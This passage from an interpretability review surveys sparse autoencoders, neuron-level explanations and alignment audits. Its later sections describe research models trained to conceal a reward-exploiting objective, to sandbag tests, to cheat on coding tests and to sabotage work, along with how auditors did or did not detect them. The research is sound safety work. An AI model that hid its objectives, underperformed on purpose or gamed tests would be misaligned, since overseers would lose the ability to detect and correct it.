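The network represented the force almost exactly when given two past positions, and the ellipse almost exactly when given 100. With 100, it apparently fitted a curve to the past positions and continued it. It also predicted more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Rewarding accuracy would therefore favour Kepler's concepts in this case, even though Newton's are more fundamental.

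These results are some evidence against the idea that accurate prediction leads to a single set of concepts. The networks had the same architecture and learned from the same kind of orbits, but what they learned depended on how much of the past they could use. This fits the *Umwelt* hypothesis of Bosch and colleagues better. Someone who expects convergence could reply that an ellipse and a force describe the same reality, and that a network trained on many more tasks would need both descriptions.

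Although the two networks differed, both had learned human concepts. An overseer using probes would still have to know in advance which concept to look for, a limitation that Liu and colleagues point out. In the network that was tracking ellipses, a probe explained 90% of the variance in force, which could be mistaken for good evidence that it was using Newton's law. Liu and colleagues used a simpler setup than the original, with one planet and one time interval, and did not repeat the tests of further training. It remains open whether the network that represented the force almost exactly would use it on a new task.

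### Proteins, genomes and blood

Chess and orbits are useful tests because people already know a great deal about them. Biology offers a better chance of finding something new. Protein models, for example, learn from amino acid sequences, which come from evolution rather than from people.

Much of what researchers have found inside protein models is familiar, as it was in AlphaZero. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes earlier work, InterPLM, which found thousands of interpretable features in ESM-2. These features matched things biologists already study, such as the sites where other molecules bind.

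*RumiFold* (2026) trained a language model to fold proteins and answer questions about them, and gives a rough count of how many of the model's features match human concepts. The paper trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's internal representation of a folded protein and compared the resulting features with more than 9,000 annotated concepts from Swiss-Prot, a protein database. A feature received a label only if it predicted a concept in new proteins better than an untrained dictionary did. 13.7% of the features met this standard, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary. Most of the labelled features detected a particular protein family or a recurring part of a protein.

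Some of the other 86.3% may be real properties that biologists haven't recorded, since a missing annotation counted against a feature. But others may be fragments of known concepts, or products of one autoencoder run that would not appear in another. *RumiFold* reports no experiments that removed or added a feature, so it is unknown which of them affect the model's answers. The model was also exposed to human concepts, because it answers questions that use biologists' vocabulary.

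Researchers need evidence from outside the model to show that an unlabelled feature is a discovery. The interpretability company Goodfire reports such a case in its work on Pleiades, which the company Prima Mente developed to model DNA and the chemical marks on it. Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA in blood, and researchers found that its decisions depended mainly on patterns in the fragments' lengths. According to the trade publication GEN, such fragments reflect how DNA was packed inside the cell and how the cell died, so a link with disease is biologically plausible.

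To check the finding, the researchers used it to build a simple classifier that people could understand, then tested the classifier on an independent group of patients. Goodfire reports that it generalised better than previously published kinds of marker. This is a stronger check than matching a feature to a database, because the pattern had to work without the original model and on new patients. It doesn't show that the disease causes the pattern, which could instead be linked to age or some other condition.

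Goodfire's *Life Sciences* calls the link between DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model. The link was new, but any biologist can measure fragment length, so nobody had to learn a new concept to use the result. The same page describes a genome project that predicted whether 839,000 genetic variants cause disease. Its predictions were checked against ClinVar, a database of variants that people have already classified. Agreement with those classifications cannot confirm a property that experts have missed.

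A model's accurate predictions can also lead to new medical markers, whether or not anyone understands its internals. *FINGERS-7B*, a medical model, identified patterns of gut microbes that predict cognitive decline three to five years before symptoms. Given one person who will decline and one who won't, it rates the first as higher risk about 89% of the time. That figure measures how informative the patterns are, and the network could score this high even if it represented them in a way no biologist could follow.

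### How many could people learn?

The grandmasters improved on eight of 13 concepts, or 62%. These 13 came from the roughly 1.7% of the original vectors that had passed both filters, so 62% is not an estimate of the share of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts that people can learn. Even if the 62% holds for everything that passed, the share for the whole collection could be anywhere from about 1%, if people could learn none of the discarded vectors, to above 99%, if they could learn all of them.

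The true figure is unlikely to be near either end, because the discarded vectors were a mixture. Some were already human concepts, which people could learn, and some described a single position and were hardly concepts. Others may have been real concepts that the student network failed to learn from a few examples. The data don't show how large each group was. The search also missed any concept that AlphaZero doesn't represent as a sparse direction.

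Using a network as the student makes the sample even harder to interpret. An earlier version of AlphaZero has the same architecture and has played the same kind of games, so it may easily learn things that people would find very hard to learn. It may also fail to learn from a few examples what a grandmaster could understand from one sentence of explanation.

Even for the concepts that reached the grandmasters, it is unclear why some lessons failed. Scores stayed the same on three concepts and fell on two. Those concepts may be beyond human players, or the final puzzles may have been harder. The players also had limited time and could not ask AlphaZero what it would do if they played something else. One player's success is enough to prove that a concept is learnable, but no number of failed lessons can prove that it isn't. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the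 work, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) allow that some concepts may be intrinsically hard for humans.

Researchers could get closer to a real estimate by drawing vectors at random before any filtering, checking that AlphaZero plays differently when each one is suppressed, and teaching them to players while a control group studies other puzzles. This would be expensive with world champions as students, and it would work best in subjects like chess, where a strong program can check the answers.

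## How much of a language model can be described in human terms

Grandmasters had to learn AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas from puzzles. Language models ought to be easier to describe, because they learn from text that people wrote. In October 2026, two researchers gave very different figures for how much of a language model people can understand, but they were counting different things. One estimated that about 90% of the units he had examined in a language model had one recognisable function. The other replied that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

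Each layer of a transformer reads a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Much of the computation happens in blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). "Neuron" here means one unit in an MLP.

### Building a dictionary of features

Anthropic (2022) reported that neurons with a single clear meaning seemed rare in large language models. The usual explanation was superposition, in which features share neurons. In work for its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic tried to design networks whose neurons would not mix meanings, decided that this wouldn't work, and turned to sparse autoencoders.

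A sparse autoencoder takes an activation h, converts it into a long list of feature strengths f, and rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that without the last term, a network with a large middle layer could copy its input, and its features would then mean nothing in particular. The penalty λ discourages the use of many features at once, so the autoencoder has to find patterns that recur.

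The penalty can also produce features for concepts that the model doesn't have. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the dictionary has a direction for dogs, (1, 0), one for French, (0, 1), and a third at (0.71, 0.71). A French text about dogs produces the activation (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder could represent it as 0.71 of dogs plus 0.71 of French, for a total of 1.42, or as 1 of the third direction. The second has a smaller penalty, so the autoencoder uses a single "French dogs" feature even if the model processes the language and the subject separately.

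### Writing and scoring descriptions

Researchers usually describe a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most and asking a language model what they have in common. Strong activations are the easiest to explain, so a description written this way may fit weaker ones poorly. *NeuronScope* (2026) adds that a single description of a unit with several meanings tends to be vague. It addresses this by having AI agents repeatedly check each description against the unit's activations and revise it.

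A description is only useful if it predicts something. In a simulation test, a second model reads the description and a new passage, then guesses how active the feature will be at each word. The score measures how well the guesses match the real activations. In a detection test, the model predicts only whether the feature will fire somewhere in the passage. OpenAI ran an early project of this kind on neurons in 2023. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata, who started the project, reports that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

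Neither test shows what a feature does. To find out, researchers turn the feature up or switch it off and check whether the model's output changes as the description implies. Even a successful test can mislead, because a description that holds at one strength need not hold at another. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one direction that made a language model perform four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it. He also found two directions that each made the model perform one task and together made it perform an unrelated third. He searched for these directions deliberately, so they may be unusual.

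*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria that researchers use to judge whether a unit has a single meaning, including firing on a coherent set of inputs, having a short description and playing one causal role. These criteria are related but not equivalent, so a unit can meet one and fail another.

The tests also need a baseline, because a neat description of a network is weak evidence unless the same procedure fails on a network that has learned nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people, and the standard analysis found apparent responses to social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

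### What the dictionaries leave out

No sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations perfectly, and whatever it misses has no description. How large this gap appears depends on how researchers report it. They often put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how much its loss (its error in predicting text) increases. Suppose the loss is 2.2 for the original model, 2.4 with the autoencoder inserted, and 10 with the layer's output set to zero. Researchers would usually report that the autoencoder recovers (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2.2), or 97%, of the performance.

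Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that such figures greatly understate the damage. He asked how much computation it would take to train a model that performed as badly. In the invented example, suppose no model could get its loss below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. The avoidable loss has then risen from 0.5 to 0.7. If training with ten times the computation divides the avoidable loss by 1.4, which is roughly realistic, the model with the autoencoder inserted performs like one trained with a tenth of the computation. Bushnaq's own estimate for the best autoencoders of 2024 was that inserting one usually left a model performing like one trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the original computation. Leo Gao largely agreed, but added that explainability was also a measure of quality, alongside reconstruction. Neel Nanda of Google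 DeepMind also thought the point was right, but warned that the conversion into computation is hard to do accurately.

Sparse autoencoders also gave disappointing results on practical tasks, where useful features might have made up for poor reconstruction. Kantamneni and colleagues found that they had no advantage over logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026). *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary by Chris Potts of Stanford University, reports that autoencoders also did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of steering models and detecting concepts in them. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on autoencoder features were worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising harmful requests of unfamiliar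 kinds, and it gave autoencoders lower priority from then on.

These comparisons are a little unfair to dictionaries, because a dictionary might reveal something nobody thought to label, while a classifier needs labelled examples of whatever it should detect. Many researchers still use dictionaries, and Neuronpedia, a site that hosts their features, lists autoencoders for models as recent as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. But retraining a dictionary on the same model often produces different features, so it is unclear whether the concepts come from the model or from the dictionary.

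### The return to neurons

Neurons don't raise that question, because the model itself uses them. In most current language models, a neuron reads the residual stream x in two ways and multiplies the results:

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\mathrm{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\mathrm{up}}\cdot x),\qquad \text{output}=a\,w_{\mathrm{down}}$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. The first factor therefore acts as a gate, and the second can make the activation positive or negative. The neuron can only add or subtract multiples of one fixed vector, w_down. Researchers often treat the activation's two signs, or poles, as separate units.

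*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that explanations built from neurons can be as compact as those built from autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects.

Shabalin and Piotrowski, working at Anthropic, then compared neurons with transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. In 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, many features were copies of single neurons. These copies often accounted for about half of all feature activity in late layers, and for over 80% in the largest Gemma 3 model. With a small trained correction, a model running on only its strongest neurons also matched the original's predictions more closely than one running on transcoder features. The transcoders still reconstructed the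 activations better, which suggests some of what they reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

Transcoders kept a clear advantage only in representing very specific things. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that represent particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature fired on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron did so in almost none. Yet the neurons had scored 0.988 out of 1 on the standard statistical test for this, so a high score on that test doesn't show that a unit represents the concept.

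### Goodfire's case

Cammarata's essay, published in October 2026, makes the boldest claim about neurons. He works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire therefore has a commercial reason to want networks to be understandable, although some of the evidence for the claim comes from researchers elsewhere.

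Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two related things, and he can't yet explain the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. He says the numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines.

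Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to detect a mixture of unrelated things grew that way from something simpler. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture. He also reinterprets early evidence from image networks in *Zoom In*, which he wrote with Olah and others. The paper showed a car feature apparently spreading into unrelated dog neurons, and they took this to be superposition. He now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons.

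Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), is more careful. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts in which a router sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of many MLP blocks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced what drove each neuron and what used its output, and found that most neurons had one causal role or one that far outweighed the rest. One neuron, for example, responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. They traced random directions as a control, since a method that found tidy roles for any direction would provide no evidence about neurons in particular.

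The team had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

- A judge used the description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A model used it to simulate strong activations word by word. Putting these in place of the real ones undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
- A model used it to write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

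The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, and the neuron fires strongly in one passage in a thousand. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly pick 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its picks would be right. A harder test would use passages that fit the description but don't activate the neuron. The third result is more impressive, since it would be hard to write record-breaking examples from a vague description. But it shows only that the description includes something that activates the neuron, which may also respond to other things.

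### What a neuron adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps produce "John" in two unrelated facts, about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix computing with the Bible, but its effect on the output is simple and the same in both cases. An older automatic description of the neuron's inputs had missed this effect entirely.

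Shone and Dunlap read neurons' outputs with the J-lens, which finds the concepts a model is ready to put into words. The method comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented something related to the fact.

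The other 99% of neurons do not necessarily have a single meaning. A neuron could fire on a dozen unrelated subjects and still pass, provided it adds one concept at a time. The J-lens also looks for things a model could say, so if a neuron contributed one concept with a name and something else with no name, the method might well count only the first. This is a serious limitation for studying concepts people lack, which matter most in this debate.

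In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for detecting harmful text and for steering. Without extra training, neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had shown a similar shortfall against trained classifiers. For steering, neurons matched trained methods.

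### Replies from critics

Potts called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gave the estimate of less than 0.01%. Both replies appear in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Hilton's figure is at least as informal as Cammarata's. The two figures are compatible because a person can know what every part of a machine does without knowing how the parts work together. If 3% of neurons are unexplained and spread evenly, a mechanism of 100 neurons has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of them.

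The connections between features can also be hard to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that even perfectly labelled features would have to communicate through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features. Some connections will then be side effects of this compression that do nothing or do harm, and a person reading the weights could mistake them for useful ones. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also expects this sort of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because compression everywhere would create too much noise. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons while much of the network remained hard to read.

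inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked the claim that only a few neurons matter at a time. Goodfire's test had left alone a "shared expert" that processes every token. Counting it, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. The group then took 23 open models and found how many neurons each must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

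| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. An overseer who wanted to explain one word from the largest Gemma 3 model would have to account for 286,000 neurons, even if each had a perfect label. Software could do much of the reading, and a given question might involve only a few neurons, as with verb agreement. The figures don't measure whether the neurons have clear meanings, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% estimate.

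A rise of 2.9% may not be small, either. On the invented curve above, the loss would go from 2.2 to about 2.26, equivalent to training with less than half the computation. The discarded activations may also support rare abilities that hardly affect the average loss.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that Goodfire's results also depend on which texts it used, because a theory of a model should predict what the model does in new situations. The post suggests trying gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and prompts containing a new pattern that the model must learn as it reads. Overseers care most about inputs like these, and a neuron's description might not hold on them.

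The evidence supports the claim that most neurons do something a person can describe when they fire strongly on ordinary text. The evidence is much weaker for weak activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as coherent as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably less coherent across the full range.

### Addition on a clock

A mechanism can be legible even if no person would use it. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to zero after 112. The network had never seen any language. It treats each number *a* as an angle on a circle, with w = 2πk/113 for some whole number *k*, and combines the two angles with a school identity:

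$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb$$

It then gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos w(a + b − c). The score is highest, at 1, when *c* is the correct sum. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998, so a small error could change the result. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of *k*. With k = 40, the same wrong answer scores −0.61. Adding just these two scores gives 2 for the right answer and about 0.39 for the wrong one.

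Large language models use related methods for ordinary sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in 2025 that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for overall size. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59. One set of features approximated the answer while another computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it had reached 95, the model instead described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the one.

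Anyone who knows trigonometry can follow the circular method and use it to predict where the network will make mistakes. So the concepts are human ones, but nobody adds this way, and an overseer who looked only for a "carry the one" feature would find nothing. Addition is a favourable case because it has a known right answer and a compact theory that people had already worked out, while most of what a language model does has neither.

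### Human text and reinforcement learning

The modular addition network shows that people can understand a mechanism learned without any human writing. Training on human text isn't enough to make a network easy to interpret either, and the network's design seems to matter a good deal. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an early image classifier, with later improvements to its architecture but the same data and size. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he judged 99–100% of those in the improved version easy to interpret. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* had earlier reported a consistent result for AlexNet, another image classifier, in which the main directions of variation explained more than the neurons did and were easier to understand. Perhaps neurons are worse units for interpreting older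 designs.

Human data still seems to affect which concepts appear. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, could hardly come from any other data. Colin and colleagues found that people had more trouble predicting the features of vision models trained without human labels, and McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of AlphaZero's later layers. The high percentages for language models may also partly reflect the tools, since a language model trained on human text writes the descriptions and often judges them, and it probably works best with concepts that have names.

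Reinforcement learning could weaken the connection with human text, because it rewards results whether or not a person would have reached them in the same way. Developers often train a model π to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)$$

where r is the reward and the second term is a penalty for producing outputs unlike those of the earlier model π₀. The penalty applies only to outputs. As the two skull-drawing networks of Kumar and colleagues showed, identical outputs can hide very different internal organisation.

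Current evidence suggests that reinforcement learning has not made neurons illegible. Qwen3-32B had gone through it before Cammarata examined the model, though a percentage for one finished model can't show whether its neurons were clearer before. Shone and Dunlap compared models before and after finetuning that gave them hidden or harmful behaviours, and found that the new behaviours reused functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining. This finetuning was probably much lighter than the reinforcement learning used to train today's strongest models.

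The reasoning that models write out gives more cause for concern. Arun Jose examined 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) and found that most of them, though not Anthropic's, wrote stretches of reasoning that people could not follow, then returned to clear prose for the answer. The neurons producing this text might still represent ordinary concepts. To find out, researchers could describe a model's neurons just before reinforcement learning and test the same descriptions on the finished model, using both ordinary text and the tasks it was rewarded for. If the descriptions failed mainly on the rewarded tasks, that would suggest that the training had changed the concepts the model uses for them.

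## Do audits that rely on human concepts find hidden behaviour?

An overseer who can describe a model's features still has to find out whether the model is disposed to do something harmful. Researchers investigate this by auditing the model, looking for behaviour it may not show in ordinary use. Nobody has a complete list of the real faults in any large model, so it is hard to tell what an audit missed. In most experiments, researchers therefore plant a fault in a model for others to find.

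### One objective, four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an exercise of this kind in 2025. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The model first learned from invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 things reward models wrongly prefer, such as recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide why.

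Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed. This is weak evidence that access to the weights and data helps, because only one team lacked it. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was this team.

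The result also doesn't show whether the teams succeeded because of internal features or training data, since the successful teams had access to both. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active when the model pursued its objective. They also had the model generate the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the generated text sometimes revealed the objective. This happened in only 1.2% of samples, but 100 samples would have a 70% chance of including at least one that revealed it.

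Later work suggests that the training data mattered a great deal. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents attempted the same task. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one that was not. The autoencoder may have been mainly an indirect way to search those documents, and an auditor of a real model might have no such documents to find.

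Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. Talking to it revealed almost nothing about its objective, but they found one promising feature in an autoencoder that was not trained on the invented documents. The feature fired on those documents and also when the model exploited very different biases, such as quoting a country's population in brackets or recommending a film. In the original Llama, the same feature had responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor relying on that description would have had little reason to suspect it. The researchers already knew which biases to look for, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't.

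### Fifty-six models

One planted objective is a small sample, but in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They used four training procedures for each behaviour, which gave 56 models. Some flattered every user, while others favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions or gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

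| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied passages for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Many varied prompts with the start of the answer supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

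The three best tools used a second AI model to write the prompts, and none of them looked inside the audited model. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. Tools that use the model's internals helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. They raised the average success rate on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, the rate stayed at about 34%. Across all tools, agents succeeded only 22.2% of the time on the most resistant models.

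Internal features sometimes helped the agent substantially. One model's answers were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user discussed specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs by conversation alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features about government and regulation helped it decide what to ask. The features were not essential, however, since the agent also found the behaviour in 15 runs by using varied prompts.

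In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder showed directly relevant features, about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. They had trouble turning correctly labelled features into hypotheses about behaviour. Agents made similar mistakes with evidence from conversations. When summaries described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic, they concluded that it was flattering the user.

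All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to score below their true ability on some tests. Another team spent 160 person-hours examining the models and classified only one correctly. It caught one of the underperforming models, missed the other and flagged all three harmless ones. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, the team classified two correctly, compared with the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

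The team had also used linear probes, which gave a correct warning about one model but raised false alarms about others. The team found the results hard to interpret and trust. We can't infer much about the usual error rate from one team and five models, but the result shows that a probe for a familiar concept like deception can be partly right and still be inconclusive.

Audits work much better when a model doesn't hide what it is doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but didn't teach them to evade auditors. An AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each of these models and two harmless ones. Within two hours, a person reading the most suspicious conversations had identified all five models correctly. The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one saboteur,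 because the clear cases got lost among thousands of transcripts.

### Turning activations into sentences

Because agents struggle to turn features into hypotheses, several groups have built tools that describe activations in ordinary sentences. An *activation oracle* is a copy of a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether they represent the user as a doctor. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) report that oracles matched or exceeded earlier methods on auditing tests. In *AuditBench*, oracles were among the best of the tools that examine a model's internals.

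It is hard to know where an oracle's answer comes from. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that oracles often give vague or invented answers. Oracles are also hard to evaluate, because they may recover the text the model was reading and work out the answer from that. According to *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), such tools may also rely on knowledge stored in their own weights. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that an oracle can have blind spots for particular concepts, so a concept it doesn't mention may still be present in the activations.

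*Natural language autoencoders* describe activations without needing a question. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs of text. Another, the reconstructor, uses only that text to produce an estimate ĥ of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², and score the reconstructions by the share of the variance in the activations that they explain. The verbaliser is first trained to imitate summaries written by Claude, which gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

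No person labels the explanations, so the training doesn't directly reward a human simulator, a reporter that outputs what people would believe. But the training starts from summaries that are Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking, so some bias towards what people would believe may remain.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the method on the 2025 model with the planted objective. Without access to the training data, agents using the method found the objective 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents using other tools. Sparse autoencoders found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but no feature for the idea that connected them.

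This is a real advance, although most attempts still failed and the result depended on which layer the verbaliser read. It is also unclear how the verbaliser worked, because it began as a copy of the audited model and its own weights contained traces of the invented study. It may have drawn on those traces as well as on the activation it was given. A correct explanation would help an auditor either way, but it doesn't prove that the verbaliser read the activation correctly.

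### Fluent descriptions that are false

Natural language autoencoders also produce false claims. When the text was a rhyme about a rabbit, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such claims at a substantial rate that barely changed during training. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than those about specific details, as were claims that recurred across neighbouring words. Auditors can check claims about the text but usually not those about the model's internal reasoning.

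Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training needn't remove false claims, because they don't necessarily make the activation harder to reconstruct. The reconstructor only has to identify the activation, and a false description can be enough for that. For example, if someone points out a whale as "that enormous fish", the listener knows which animal they mean even though a whale isn't a fish.

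An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports the argument. True explanations always won when compared with explanations of a different activation. When compared with fluent copies in which one, two or four claims had been made false, they won only 56% to 64% of the time, and guessing would win 50%. The false copies increased the reconstruction error by only 0.06 degrees, while explanations of a different activation increased it by about 24 degrees.

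The reconstruction is already some distance from the target, and a false claim moves it almost at right angles to that error, so the error barely grows. If the error has length 1 and the false claim shifts the reconstruction by 0.1, the new error is √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005. That is an increase of 0.5%, compared with 10% for a shift directly away from the target. Training for better reconstruction therefore puts very little pressure on the verbaliser to correct such claims.

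False wording may sometimes help the reconstruction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) audited 1,517 claims from a tool trained on one small model and examined false wording that the reconstruction depends on. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) developed changes to the method that reduce the number of false claims, and extended the tool to read several layers and positions at once. Results on all their auditing tests improved early in training, but longer training made some of them worse, so a better reconstruction score does not guarantee a better audit.

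### What internal evidence changed

Anthropic used these explanations in 2026 to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In the clearest case, an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Russian appeared in the explanations long before the answer began, as if the model had identified the user as a Russian speaker. Researchers therefore looked for faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. They found some, which confirmed the explanation independently.

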